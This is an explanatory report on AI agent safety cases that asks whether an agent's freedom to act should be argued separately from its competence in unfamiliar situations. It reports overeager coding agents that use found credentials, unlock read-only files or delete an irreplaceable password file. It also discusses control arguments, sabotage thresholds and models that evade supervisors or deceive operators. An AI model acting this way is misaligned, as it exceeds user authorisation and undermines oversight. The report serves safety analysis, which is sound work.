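# Should safety cases for AI agents treat freedom to act separately from competence in unfamiliar situations?

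## The two properties and what a safety case must show

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or changing database records. Most current agents run on a large language model. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and aircraft have long written safety cases, and researchers, governments and AI developers have recently begun to work out what one for an AI system should contain.

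Two properties matter in almost any safety case for an AI agent: how freely the agent acts, and how well it copes with situations that nobody tested. People who write about agents disagree on whether a safety case should treat these as two claims or one, and some would start from other properties altogether.

### What an agent is made of

The word "agent" has no agreed definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that even two leading developers differ: OpenAI's definition emphasizes a system doing tasks independently for its user, while Anthropic's emphasizes a model directing its own process and tool use. A list of parts is more useful for safety purposes. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, write an agent as S = (M, H, E, U). M is the model. H is the "harness", the software around the model that supplies its instructions, memory,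 tools, credentials and stopping rules. E is the environment, meaning whatever the agent's actions change, and U is the user or institution that delegates authority. U does not include the people affected by those actions, since they may have delegated nothing.

Many writers call the surrounding software a scaffold. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) reserves "harness" for the part that keeps the agent running and "scaffold" for added tools and memory. The distinction rarely matters for safety, so this report uses "scaffold" for both.

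These parts work in a loop. The model receives the task and a description of the current state, and produces a next step, such as a database query. The scaffold turns that output into a real command, may hold it back for approval, runs it, and feeds the result to the model as new input. This repeats until the task is finished or a stopping rule applies. An agent therefore keeps meeting situations that its own earlier steps helped to create, which is one reason a tester cannot list them all in advance. The loop also makes good and bad behaviour depend on the whole arrangement. Zhu and Cai note that a developer can change what the agent achieves without touching the model, by changing the available commands or the form in which results come back.

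### One table, three questions

Suppose a company sets up an agent to clear inactive customers out of its main database. The agent has to copy the records of anyone who has bought nothing for some years into an archive, then remove them from the live tables. Partway through, it finds an undocumented table whose columns look like customer data. The table could be an unneeded leftover from an old migration, or it could be the only list of customers whose records the company must keep because of a lawsuit.

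When an agent could delete a database table, we can ask whether it is allowed to, whether it would do so without being asked, and whether it correctly judges what the table is. Each of these can go wrong separately, though people tend to conflate them because all three go wrong at once in the disaster they imagine. An agent that always asks first may still mistake the table for a leftover copy and tell a busy administrator so, and the administrator then approves the deletion. Another agent, with no permission to delete, might find an administrator's password in a settings file, use it, and remove a table that really was unneeded. Nobody should want to run that agent again, even though no valuable data was lost.

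(Words like "judge" and "recognise", applied to an agent, describe patterns in its behaviour and imply nothing about understanding. Reid and colleagues adopt the same convention.)

### Assertiveness: latitude and initiative

The first two questions both concern *assertiveness*: how freely an agent chooses among actions and carries them out without asking. It has two parts.

*Latitude* is the freedom people give the agent: its tools, permissions, and the actions that need no approval. They set it before the run starts, and an auditor can in principle determine it from the configuration. *Initiative* is how readily the agent acts without asking, which an auditor can learn only by watching the agent run.

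An agent can show initiative within its latitude, for example by using its deletion rights when it could have checked first. It can also show initiative by going beyond what the user authorised. Latitude and authorisation often differ. The company's administrator may have given the agent deletion rights over the whole database because that was quicker to set up, while the person who wrote the instructions meant it to delete only the records of inactive customers. Deleting the mystery table would then be within the agent's latitude but outside its authorisation.

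An *overeager action* serves the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorised. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an action as overeager if the user's prompt does not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something in the environment or reads from a place marked in advance as sensitive, such as a folder of access keys. An intention that the agent never carries out does not count. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) separates overeagerness from sabotage, where a model works towards a goal at odds with the user's. Its tests use ordinary situations, such as one where the agent's own credential fails and a colleague's valid one is in a nearby file, or one where the file the agent needs to edit is read-only and a single command would unlock it.

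The word "implicitly" matters in that definition of A because an agent may have to infer its limits. In one scenario, Qu and colleagues casually asked four commercial and open-source coding agents to tidy a folder of five files. Two of the files were trash. Another looked old but held the only copy of a live system's passwords, and three of the four agents deleted it. The researchers class this as a failure to infer what the user had authorised, distinct from a failure of capability. They are right about capability, since any of these agents can delete a file or leave it alone. But no one had told the agents which files were off limits, so inferring the limit took judgement about what an unfamiliar file was for.

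### Competence under uncertainty

*Competence under uncertainty* is how well an agent acts, recovers from mistakes and recognises its limits in situations unlike those in which it was tested. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) lists ambiguous instructions, noisy or incomplete observations, and weaknesses in the agent's own components as sources of this uncertainty. The archiving agent could face all three. The company may have no precise definition of "inactive", the table has no description, and a note about the lawsuit that the agent read early in the run may no longer be in its memory.

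*Capability*, by contrast, is what a model can achieve at its best under test conditions. A *capability evaluation* tries to find that upper limit, usually with tools and prompts chosen to bring out the model's best performance. The clearest case for keeping the ideas apart comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). One of its measures is robustness to a changed environment, defined as the agent's success rate after harmless changes (renamed parameters, reordered fields) divided by its success rate before them, capped at 1. An agent that completes 90% of its tasks before the changes and 45% after them scores 0.5. A less capable agent that completes 60% both before and after scores 1, and is the better choice in the changed environment.

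Rabanser and colleagues also measure whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results, for example whether it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. This comes close to measuring whether an agent "recognises its limits", because an agent that knew its guess about the table was weak could stop and ask. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. Renamed fields are less unfamiliar than a table of unknown purpose, so a good robustness score would be only partial evidence of competence in unfamiliar situations.

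The division into three questions is also harder to apply when an agent asks before acting. If the archiving agent stops to ask about the table, it may have low initiative or it may have judged correctly that it does not know enough, and an observer would see the same behaviour either way. An agent that asks about everything looks restrained but may not know which of its questions matter.

### What other writers call these things

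Almost no one in this literature uses the term "assertiveness", and the terms they do use overlap badly, "autonomy" worst of all. There is no standard way to classify or measure an agent's autonomy, according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) use "autonomy" for the extent to which designers intend an agent to run without its user, and "agency" for the capacity to carry out an intention, which depends on the agent's tools. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, follow their definition of autonomy but define agency as what the system can perceive and affect. Reid and colleagues define agency as a capacity to act purposefully, which is closer to an ability than to a permission. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) split "autonomy"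 in two, by analogy with an employee who is able to do a job but still needs a manager's approval.

| Source | Their word | Nearest term here |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | autonomy | latitude (which actions need the user) |
| Safin and Balta | agency | latitude (tools and data) |
| Zheng and colleagues | allowed autonomy level | latitude |
| Zheng and colleagues | autonomous capability level | capability |
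| Reid and colleagues | autonomy | latitude and initiative together |
| Reid and colleagues | agency | capability |
| Zhu and Cai | policy competence | competence under uncertainty, in part |
| Rabanser and colleagues | reliability | competence under uncertainty, mostly |
| Qu and colleagues; Lim and Neo | overeagerness | initiative beyond what the user authorised |

The governance frameworks mostly have terms for latitude, or how freely an agent acts, which they treat as a setting that a developer or employer chooses. Initiative is named separately mainly in recent work on overeager agents, which examined what agents did under the settings they had.

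### What a safety case contains

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes four components of a safety case. The objective is the top-level claim that the system is safe enough in some specified sense. The arguments break that claim into smaller ones and explain why these together establish it. The evidence supports the smaller claims, and the scope is the set of conditions under which all this holds. The system counts as unsafe until the argument succeeds, and the claim has to concern outcomes, so showing that the developer followed good practice is not enough.

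For the archiving agent, the claim might be that over the next six months it will not destroy any record the company needs. The evidence might include the permission settings and the logs of trial runs on a copy of the database. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, expects safety cases for AI to combine several kinds of evidence, including experiments, conceptual and mathematical arguments, facts about the organisation, and a capable and motivated team's failed attempts to break the safeguards. The scope would specify the model version, the scaffold, the database, and which changes call for a new case, as adding a tool probably would.

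A good safety case also records what could undermine it. Assurance 2.0, a method for writing safety cases, calls these things "defeaters". *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) applies the method to a coding agent. The administrator's password in the settings file would be a defeater for any claim that rests on the agent's own account having no deletion rights. Critics have long complained that safety cases can give false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on how well such cases work.

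Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the arguments into four types, with a robber and a diamond as illustration.

- **Inability:** the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting (the robber is an infant).
- **Control:** measures around the system prevent it from causing the harm (the robber is in jail).
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause the harm but dependably does not (the robber does not steal).
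- **Deference:** other AI systems, which people have good reason to trust, vouch for its safety (the head of the security firm says the diamond is safe).

The scheme was designed for catastrophes, but it also fits smaller losses, except for the inability argument. That argument holds that an agent lacks the capability to cause the harm, even if nothing restricts its actions. Deleting a table takes only one short command, so the argument fails for the archiving agent, as it does for most everyday damage by agents.

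A safety case addresses latitude through a control argument. If the agent's account cannot delete undocumented tables, and the agent cannot get round that limit, its judgement about them hardly matters. For control arguments, Clymer and colleagues assume the worst about initiative, namely that the system pursues its best available strategy for causing harm. But a useful agent must keep some power to act, and the archiving agent has to delete something. For the actions the agent can still take, the case needs a trustworthiness argument, which must show that the agent will stay within what the user authorised (initiative) and judge correctly what it finds (competence). The argument must also show that good behaviour in tests will continue in use, where conditions shift and rare inputs, such as undocumented tables, turn up.

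When an agent defers to an adviser, the adviser must meet both requirements in the agent's place, by having good judgement and reporting honestly. A program that approves or blocks each deletion is a control measure rather than an adviser, even if a language model runs it.

### The question and three answers

Should a safety case for an agent treat its assertiveness separately from its competence under uncertainty?

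One position is that a safety case should make separate claims about an agent's freedom to act and its competence in unfamiliar situations, each with its own evidence, because a developer can change either one without changing the other.

A second view is that the two properties can only be judged together, because how much freedom is safe depends on how well the agent copes with unfamiliar situations. Safin and Balta argue similarly that the less available people are to correct an agent's errors, the less the agent should be able to affect.

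The third position is that the analysis should start with the harm, here the loss of records the company must keep, and trace its causes back through the whole system. The analysis should include either property only where it contributes to that harm.

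## The case for arguing the two separately

Engineers distinguished a machine's freedom from its competence well before anyone built agents on language models. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) made this distinction in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, a response to a US Defense Science Board report on autonomy in military systems. They complained that people treat autonomy as a single quantity when the word has two everyday senses. *Self-sufficiency* is the ability to look after oneself, as in a person who can live independently. *Self-directedness* is freedom from outside control, as in an autonomous region. Neither implies the other, and each combination causes its own problems.

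| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| **High self-directedness** | Over-trust | Not well understood |
| **Low self-directedness** | Burden | Under-reliance |

A machine with little ability and little freedom to act is a burden on its operators. Over-trust means letting a machine run freely in a situation beyond its abilities. Under-reliance means giving a machine less freedom than its abilities allow, as NASA did with its early Mars rovers. The rovers could do a good deal by themselves, but a large team of engineers directed them closely because a failure on Mars would have been very expensive and NASA did not fully trust them. When a machine is both capable and free to act, the people working with it may not be able to tell what it is doing, why, or when it will finish.

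The rovers show that a single machine's freedom can change without its competence changing. NASA could have given them more freedom by a decision on Earth, and they would have been no better at coping with Mars. Self-directedness is close to what the previous section called latitude, and self-sufficiency is close to competence, though it covers ordinary conditions as well as unfamiliar ones. Nothing in the table matches initiative very well, such as looking for an administrator's password, which a Mars rover does not do.

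Bradshaw and colleagues wanted designers to raise both properties together and keep them in balance, rather than deal with each in isolation. They also insisted that self-sufficiency is "always relative to a situation". For example, a household thermostat works well indoors but would be useless outdoors in Antarctica. Both points pose difficulties for the argument below.

### Versions for language-model agents

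Feng and colleagues argue that a developer can choose how far an agent involves its user without changing the model, the tools or the computer it runs on. As an example, they take a request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States and describe how an agent would handle it at five levels, each named after the user's role. An *operator* plans the research and calls on the agent for search terms or summaries. A *collaborator* edits the plan and divides the work with the agent. A *consultant* leaves the work to the agent, which asks for advice on what to read more closely. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off, for example at a login page. An *observer* can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

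They also propose that developers write an "autonomy case", modelled on a safety case, to show that an agent acts at a given level and no higher. An outside body would test the agent and issue a certificate. A developer could include the autonomy case in a safety case. For instance, the developer could argue that an agent is safe in a high-stakes setting because it will consult its user before acting, which is very nearly a separate claim about assertiveness.

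Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil wanted a procedure that reviewers across a large company could apply. They rate each system on two five-point scales.

| Level | Allowed autonomy (A): what people do | Capability (C): what the system can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call the agent for single tasks | Return a result when called |
| 2 | Take its advice and act themselves | Reason well enough to advise |
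| 3 | Supervise while it acts | Plan and use tools on a defined task |
| 4 | Set goals and limits beforehand | Plan and finish an open-ended workflow |
| 5 | Set policies | Run, monitor and adapt a whole operation |

A reviewer first rates the system's capability, which limits the level it can be allowed. A C3 system, for example, can go no higher than A3. The reviewer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, considering the possible impact, whether people can undo the system's actions, who is accountable and what safeguards exist. If the risk is unacceptable, the reviewer lowers the allowed level, as far as A1 if necessary. A system that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign before anyone deploys it.

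Their main example is a system that finds and repairs gaps in a platform for live drilling data. When a user asks for this, a supervising agent calls one sub-agent to locate the gaps, another to search the job logs for the cause, and a third to start a repair job. Each sub-agent rates only C3, but the whole system rates C4 because it breaks a goal into steps and coordinates them. The company runs it at A3, where a person approves consequential actions and can reverse them, because a bad repair job could corrupt data that other systems depend on. The company could lower it to A2, where it would only recommend repairs, and raise it again later without reassessing its capability.

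A second system, which advises oilfield engineers, rates C3, but the company allows it only A2. Nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record, and an engineer cannot undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down a well. In both cases the company held the system one level below its ceiling for reasons that had little to do with skill.

The separation is incomplete, however. The designers limited each sub-agent to three or four steps of reasoning because language models are less reliable over longer chains, and the company then cited those short chains as one of its reasons for letting the system act. The C scale also measures planning and tool use, which are capabilities, but not how the system copes with a kind of gap that nobody has seen before. So Zheng and colleagues separate freedom to act from capability, and leave competence under uncertainty to whoever reviews the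 risk.

Zhu and Cai come closer to what a safety case needs by separating three things people might mean when they say an agent has improved. *Policy competence* improves if the agent chooses better actions, or recovers from more kinds of error, through the same interface. *Action coverage* improves if it gains tools, applications or devices. *Assurance* improves if authorisation, checking, containment and recovery become more reliable. The archiving agent from the previous section would gain in policy competence if it recognised more kinds of table, in action coverage if it could also reach the billing system, and in assurance if the company began backing up everything it deleted. On this view, strong evidence may justify using a narrow agent widely within its scope, while a more capable agent may warrant less authority because its actions are harder to check.

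### The argument in four premises

Together these writers supply the material for an argument that none of them sets out in full:

1. An agent's freedom to act and its competence in unfamiliar situations can vary independently.
2. Each needs different evidence.
3. They change at different times.
4. They have different remedies.

A safety case should therefore make separate claims about an agent's freedom to act and its competence in unfamiliar situations. The premises are plausible, but each is true only under certain conditions, and they fit latitude much better than they fit initiative.

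#### Independent variation

It is easy to find cases where latitude or competence changes and the other does not. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) listed 599 outcomes that require some authority, such as deleting a file outside the working folder. It used source code inspection and experiments to establish which outcomes three coding agents could bring about under various settings, and who had to take part. In the two modes that send some actions to a reviewer, OpenAI's Codex could reach 597 of the outcomes, 318 alone and 279 only with the reviewer's agreement. In its Full Access mode, it could reach all 599 alone. Changing only a setting thus raised the share it could reach alone from 53% to 100%. Conversely, a company that installs a better model and keeps its old settings raises competence without changing latitude.

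Tools are harder to classify. Giving the archiving agent a tool to search the company's legal files increases its latitude, but also makes it more competent, because it can now find out whether a table matters to a lawsuit. Latitude also affects which situations the agent meets. An agent that can reach only the customer tables never has to judge an undocumented table. If competence is relative to a situation, as Bradshaw and colleagues say, then a claim about competence has to specify the actions and data it covers, which come from the claim about latitude.

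Initiative is harder still. Feng and colleagues' approver level requires an agent to ask before taking consequential actions, but they admit that an agent may have trouble telling which actions those are. Unless a program outside the model decides this, an instruction to ask first works only as well as the agent's judgement.

The premise also does not require the two properties to be statistically unrelated, and a safety case that assumed they were would go wrong. Suppose the archiving agent meets 100 undocumented tables in trials, 20 of which the company needs, and deletes 50 without asking. If it chose those 50 at random, the company would lose about 10 tables it needs. If it deleted only tables it had correctly identified as leftovers, the company would lose none. If it was most confident where it was most wrong, the company could lose all 20. The rate of unprompted deletion is 50% in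 all three cases. Either property can vary without the other, but nobody can calculate the harm from a separate average for each.

#### Different evidence

Arguing the two separately requires tests that respond to one property and not to the other. Freedom to act can be tested this way, as Chen and colleagues did without scoring how well an agent performed a task. An agent's ability to do something is also no evidence that it has permission. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent, employed as a research analyst, that can compose a valid order to a broker but has no authority to place it.

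The name of a setting is poor evidence of how much freedom an agent has. The coding agent OpenCode has a Plan mode that blocks its main agent from ordinary file editing. Chen and colleagues found that the agent could still run shell commands and, without anyone's approval, reach the same 537 outcomes as in the normal Build mode. A safety case therefore has to list what the agent can bring about, and even a careful list may be incomplete, because investigators can miss a route to an outcome.

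Evidence of competence comes from running the agent repeatedly in situations unlike those its developers prepared for. Zhu and Cai sensibly recommend keeping the scaffold fixed in such experiments when comparing models, and keeping the model fixed when claiming that a scaffold helped.

Initiative again causes the most difficulty, because the usual measures mix it with skill. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) criticize agent benchmarks for conflating intelligence with agency. A benchmark that counts completed tasks rewards both good reasoning and continuing without help. Lassiter and Bent list a measure with a similar fault, how often a supervisor has to step in. It counts routine approvals, which the settings may require, together with rollbacks after mistakes.

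Feng and colleagues' "assisted evaluation" has the same problem. An agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen pass mark, a user becomes gradually more involved until it succeeds, and the agent's level is the least involvement it needed. Say the pass mark is 90%. An agent that completes 80% of the tasks alone, and 93% with a user to approve actions and unblock it, is rated at the approver level. With a better model it might complete 91% alone and be rated at the observer level, even though its developer had changed nothing about when it should consult anyone. The test measures how much help an agent needs, but a safety case also has to establish how much help it will ask for.

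A tester can get round this by recording, for every undocumented table, whether the agent asked before acting and whether it was right about what the table was. Researchers who measure overeager actions do something like the first of these. Recording both in the same trials provides evidence for both claims and also shows how often the agent went ahead when it was wrong, so in this case one set of trials is better than a separate experiment for each claim.

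#### Different times

Latitude changes when somebody edits a setting, which may take seconds. Competence changes when a developer updates the model or the scaffold, but it can also change without anyone touching the agent, for example if the company reorganises its database or a new lawsuit puts certain old records off limits. Zhu and Cai point out that an agent running on a schedule can keep its credentials while policies change and the assumptions behind its permissions expire. Its latitude then stays the same even though the reasons for granting it no longer hold.

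Separate claims save work only if a typical change requires developers to revisit just one of them. Many changes affect both. Feng and colleagues propose that developers renew an autonomy certificate whenever the agent's specifications or environment change, such as when it gains a tool that can manipulate a database. Such a tool extends what the agent can do and also creates new situations in which it must judge whether to ask. A new model may also change initiative and competence at once.

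The best example supporting the premise is a purely administrative change, like moving ExxonMobil's data-repair system from A2 to A3. Zheng and colleagues correctly say that this needs no new capability rating, since the rating describes what the system can technically do. The change may still require new evidence of competence. At A2 an engineer carries out every repair and may silently correct a poor recommendation. At A3 the system starts the job itself, and a record of useful advice is weak evidence of how it would handle a repair that had stopped halfway. Raising an agent's latitude should normally require reviewing the claim about competence, though reducing it usually need not.

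#### Different remedies

If the archiving agent deletes a table the company needed, the remedy depends on the cause. If its account had rights nobody meant to give it, the administrator should remove them. If the agent misread the table, it may need documentation or a better model. If it had doubts and went ahead anyway, the developer might change its instructions or its training, or have the scaffold hold deletions for approval. The wrong remedy can be useless. A better model won't remove excessive rights, and an approval step does little good if the agent misinforms the approver.

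Bengio, Cohen and colleagues offer the most ambitious version of this premise in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They divide agency into *affordances* (the range of actions open to a system), *goal-directedness* (its drive to bring about some outcomes over others) and *intelligence* (its knowledge and its ability to use that knowledge). A person with locked-in syndrome, they say, may be very intelligent but have no affordances. They argue that an AI would need all three components to escape human control, so removing any one would remove most of that danger. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would only estimate how probable various answers are. It would be intelligent but have no goals and few affordances, so that if one restriction failed, the other would still apply.

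Affordances correspond roughly to latitude. Goal-directedness differs from initiative, because an agent can pursue a goal hard and still ask permission at every step. The larger difficulty is that the argument concerns catastrophes that only a very capable system could cause. Everyday damage, such as deleting a database table, takes very little intelligence, and an agent with poor judgement is more likely to cause it than one with good judgement.

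Bengio and colleagues also describe how their three properties affect one another. An AI confined to an isolated computer can still affect the world through the people who read its output, and skill at persuasion or hacking would give it more ways to do so. Restricting a system's freedom to act therefore works less well when the system is more capable. A scaffold can also give goals to a model that has none, by writing them into its input at every step.

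The premise is false if it means that each fault has its own remedy. Taking away the right to delete prevents the loss of the table whether the fault was excess rights, rashness or bad judgement, but it also leaves a person to do the archiving. NASA prevented accidents of that kind on Mars, but needed a large team of engineers to do so. A weaker version of the premise still holds. The remedies have different drawbacks, so an operator needs to know which property was at fault before choosing one.

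### Measuring initiative inside the model

Every problem with the argument so far has come from initiative, which is hard to tell apart from competence by watching what an agent does. Boddy and Joseph propose looking inside the model instead. They define agency by three dimensions: *preference rigidity* (how consistently a system keeps to its preferences across tasks), *independent operation* (how far it proceeds without continuous oversight), and *goal persistence* (how steadily it pursues a goal despite obstacles).

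Their method relies on the lists of numbers, called activations, that a language model computes at each of its layers as it processes text. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads some property off these numbers. Boddy and Joseph would train probes on scenarios that illustrate each dimension, and so find a direction *v* in the activations *h* that goes with, say, more independent operation. While the agent runs, a controller would add a multiple of that direction,

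*h* ← *h* + α*v*,

and adjust α until a second probe gave the desired reading, on a scale from −1 to 1. An operator could then turn an agent's independence up or down with a slider. Earlier researchers had used probes in this way to read and alter a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and social status.

If this worked, a safety case could record initiative as a setting with a value, much as it does permissions. But Boddy and Joseph report no experiment, and they say the approach still needs testing across different domains and kinds of agent.

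Their definitions give a further reason for doubt. They describe independent operation as making "reasonable assumptions" from context where another system would keep asking for clarification, and an agent needs good judgement to make reasonable assumptions. Goal persistence includes adapting one's strategy after a first attempt fails, which is part of competence as defined here. A probe trained on such scenarios might pick up both properties. Turning the slider down might then produce an agent that asks more often but also has worse judgement. One test would be to move the slider and see whether the agent's rate of asking changes while its judgements stay equally accurate.

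Until somebody does that, a safety case should not claim that an operator can set an agent's initiative from within the model. It can still use trials to support a separate claim about initiative, provided the testers score when the agent asks separately from how well it judges.

### Where to draw the line

Another objection is that researchers should not demand separate claims about freedom and competence when they cannot agree on the boundary between them. Lassiter and Bent found three kinds of autonomy scale, based on the agent's tasks, the agent's role or the user's role. They also report that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks.

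Even the writers who favour separation disagree about how to do it. Feng and colleagues would let a fairly weak agent run unattended on a simple, well-defined task. Zheng and colleagues say something similar in their text, but their table sets a maximum level of freedom for each capability level, which would rule this out. Feng and colleagues count tools under agency, but tools have no obvious place in Bradshaw and colleagues' two dimensions. Zhu and Cai put recovery from errors under both policy competence and assurance, depending on whether the model or the surrounding system does it.

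A single safety case can define its own terms without the whole field agreeing on them, as long as it uses them consistently. The main danger is that both claims omit something important because the people writing each one assume the other covers it. The most likely omission is whether the agent will stop to ask. The people who write the claim about latitude may grant the archiving agent broad deletion rights on the understanding that it will ask about anything strange. The people who test its competence may show it a series of strange tables and score only its answers, without checking whether it would have asked. Both groups could do sound work without anyone showing that the agent stops to ask.

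The safety case can close that gap with an explicit claim that the agent will not delete a table that has no description until a person has approved the deletion, and an explanation of what makes this true. If the scaffold blocks the command, the evidence is the scaffold's configuration and the results of an attempt to get around it. If the safeguard depends on the model detecting the missing description and stopping, the evidence has to come from trials, and the explicit claim belongs with the argument about competence as much as with the argument about freedom to act.

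## The case for judging the two together

A rule that the archiving agent must ask before deleting an undocumented table belongs partly to the argument about freedom and partly to the one about competence. People who would judge the two together regard such overlaps as normal. They can argue that how much freedom an agent should have depends on how able it is, that an agent can hold back at the right moment only if it notices that it is unsure, and that a more able agent may get past limits that would stop a weaker one.

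### Freedom that depends on ability

An administrator deciding whether to give an archiving agent deletion rights will want to know how often it mistakes a needed database table for an obsolete one. Granting the same right may be harmless with one agent and reckless with another, so it seems odd to approve the right without considering the agent's competence.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out this dependence in a table in *Position* (2023). They proposed levels for measuring progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks. One scale rates performance against people. An *emerging* system at least matches an unskilled person, a *competent* one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an *expert* one the 90th and an *exceptional* one the 99th, while a *superhuman* one outperforms everybody. A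 second scale describes the AI's role. The researchers estimated the performance that would probably make each role workable, separately for narrow systems, which do a limited set of tasks, and general ones.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Performance likely to "unlock" it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool | A person controls the task and hands over routine parts | Competent narrow AI |
| 2. Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it | Expert narrow AI or emerging general AI |
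| 3. Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals | Expert narrow AI or competent general AI |
| 4. Expert | The AI leads, and a person guides it or does sub-tasks | Expert general AI |
| 5. Agent | The AI acts with full autonomy | Exceptional or superhuman general AI |

Morris and colleagues use "unlock" to mean that people could successfully deploy and adopt an AI in that role. This is a forecast about use, and an AI that many people adopt as a collaborator may still be unsafe in that role. They also don't think anyone has to use the freedom that an AI's ability makes possible. They point out that even when fully self-driving cars are widely available, people will have reasons to drive themselves, such as teaching a learner or bad weather that makes the sensors unreliable.

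They do insist on considering the two scales together when assessing risk, because greater ability removes some dangers and adds others, and the AI's role alone doesn't show which. An expert general AI would probably make fewer mistakes in its tasks than a competent one, but it could put more people out of work. An exceptional one might deceive its operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal.

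Later writers have nevertheless treated the autonomy scale as separate. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes it as a dimension of human-AI interaction that plays no part in rating performance and generality. According to *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026), the levels reflect people's choices about deployment, not a system's own capacity to direct itself. In this report's terms, they are mostly levels of latitude.

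Supporters of separate assessment can reply that a decision can depend on two things that are still assessed separately. A bridge's weight limit depends on both the strength of its girders and the traffic, but engineers measure each separately. Ability alone also doesn't determine how much autonomy an agent should have, and even Zheng and colleagues use it only as an upper limit.

This reply works for the evidence but not for the whole safety case. Suppose the case claims that the archiving agent can delete any table in a certain part of the database, and that it correctly identifies 95% of unfamiliar tables. Even if both claims are true, the administrator still doesn't know whether to switch the agent on. The case also needs to claim that this much freedom is acceptable at this error rate, given how much harm a wrong deletion would do, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether the misidentified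 tables are among those the agent deletes.

Morris and colleagues' performance levels also pose a problem for this purpose because they deliberately rate what a system could do, leaving out deployment. For example, Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, as expert because it drew better than most people can. They wrote that it might have been only competent in practice, because most users could not write the prompts that brought out its best work. A safety case needs the lower, in-practice rating, and needs it for unfamiliar situations, where performance may fall further.

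### "Autonomy" as a dangerous ability

AI developers have also linked ability and freedom in their safety policies, but they have treated greater ability as a reason for more safeguards, whereas in Morris and colleagues' table it makes more freedom workable. The developers have sometimes called the ability itself "autonomy."

*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), which announced Google DeepMind's policy, listed autonomy as one of four areas in which a model might become dangerously capable, alongside biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The main concern about autonomy was that someone might use a highly autonomous model to do severe harm. Autonomy here meant what a model was able to do, regardless of what anyone had permitted it to do. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a summary of Anthropic's October 2024 policy in the AGORA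 archive, similarly lists autonomous research and development next to weapons development as a capability that calls for stricter safeguards.

More recent policies use the word "autonomy" less, or use it differently. The April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) no longer has an autonomy area. Its areas are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined area for machine-learning research and misalignment. Evaluators still take "agency" into account as a general capability. When Google looks for new risks, it considers a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances. These correspond roughly to capability, initiative and latitude, although "propensities" covers far more than acting without asking.

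OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved autonomy to a second group, which *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes as abilities that could lead to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. The group includes "Long-range Autonomy". In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

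The clearest joint treatment is in the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026. Its thresholds appear under the heading "Capability or usage threshold", and one of them requires both capability and usage. An AI system crosses it if people rely on the system heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has at least a moderate capacity for autonomous operation and subterfuge, so that it could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic results.

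Anthropic then recommends that developers support their safety argument with several distinct kinds of evidence, including restrictions that limit a model's opportunities for sabotage, tests showing that it cannot carry out sabotage unnoticed, and evidence that it has no tendency to deceive. While the risk is only just plausible, the argument may rely mostly on the model's lack of ability. People who favor judging freedom and competence separately could accept all of this, since a joint threshold determines when a developer needs an argument, but the argument itself treats freedom, ability and tendency separately.

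The two directions look contradictory only because "ability" covers different things. There is reason to trust the archiving agent with more if it gets better at working out what an unfamiliar table is for, but to restrict it if it gets better at evading its supervisors. A single model upgrade could bring both improvements, and a rule that simply matched freedom to ability would then give no sensible result. This favours dividing ability more finely, which a joint judgement was not meant to do.

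### Noticing that one is unsure

An agent can ask about every table without using any judgement, but to ask about the right ones it has to notice which of its guesses are weak. If noticing this is part of competence under uncertainty, a developer who wants to show that an agent holds back when it should also has to show something about how well it judges.

Morris and colleagues support this argument more directly than the first. They class knowing when to ask for help as a *metacognitive* ability, one that involves a system's grasp of its own abilities, and they connect it with how well a model can predict its own success. They suggest that the three roles with the most autonomy in their table may work well only if an AI is strong in such abilities. Even their fully autonomous agent knows when to consult people.

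People who favor separate treatment reply that noticing a doubt and acting on it are different things, and that researchers already measure them differently. Lassiter and Bent put measures of an agent's confidence under "learning and adaptation", and how often a supervisor steps in under "autonomy". One of the confidence measures is *discrimination*, which shows whether an agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. To measure it, a tester pairs every success with every failure and calculates the share of pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success.

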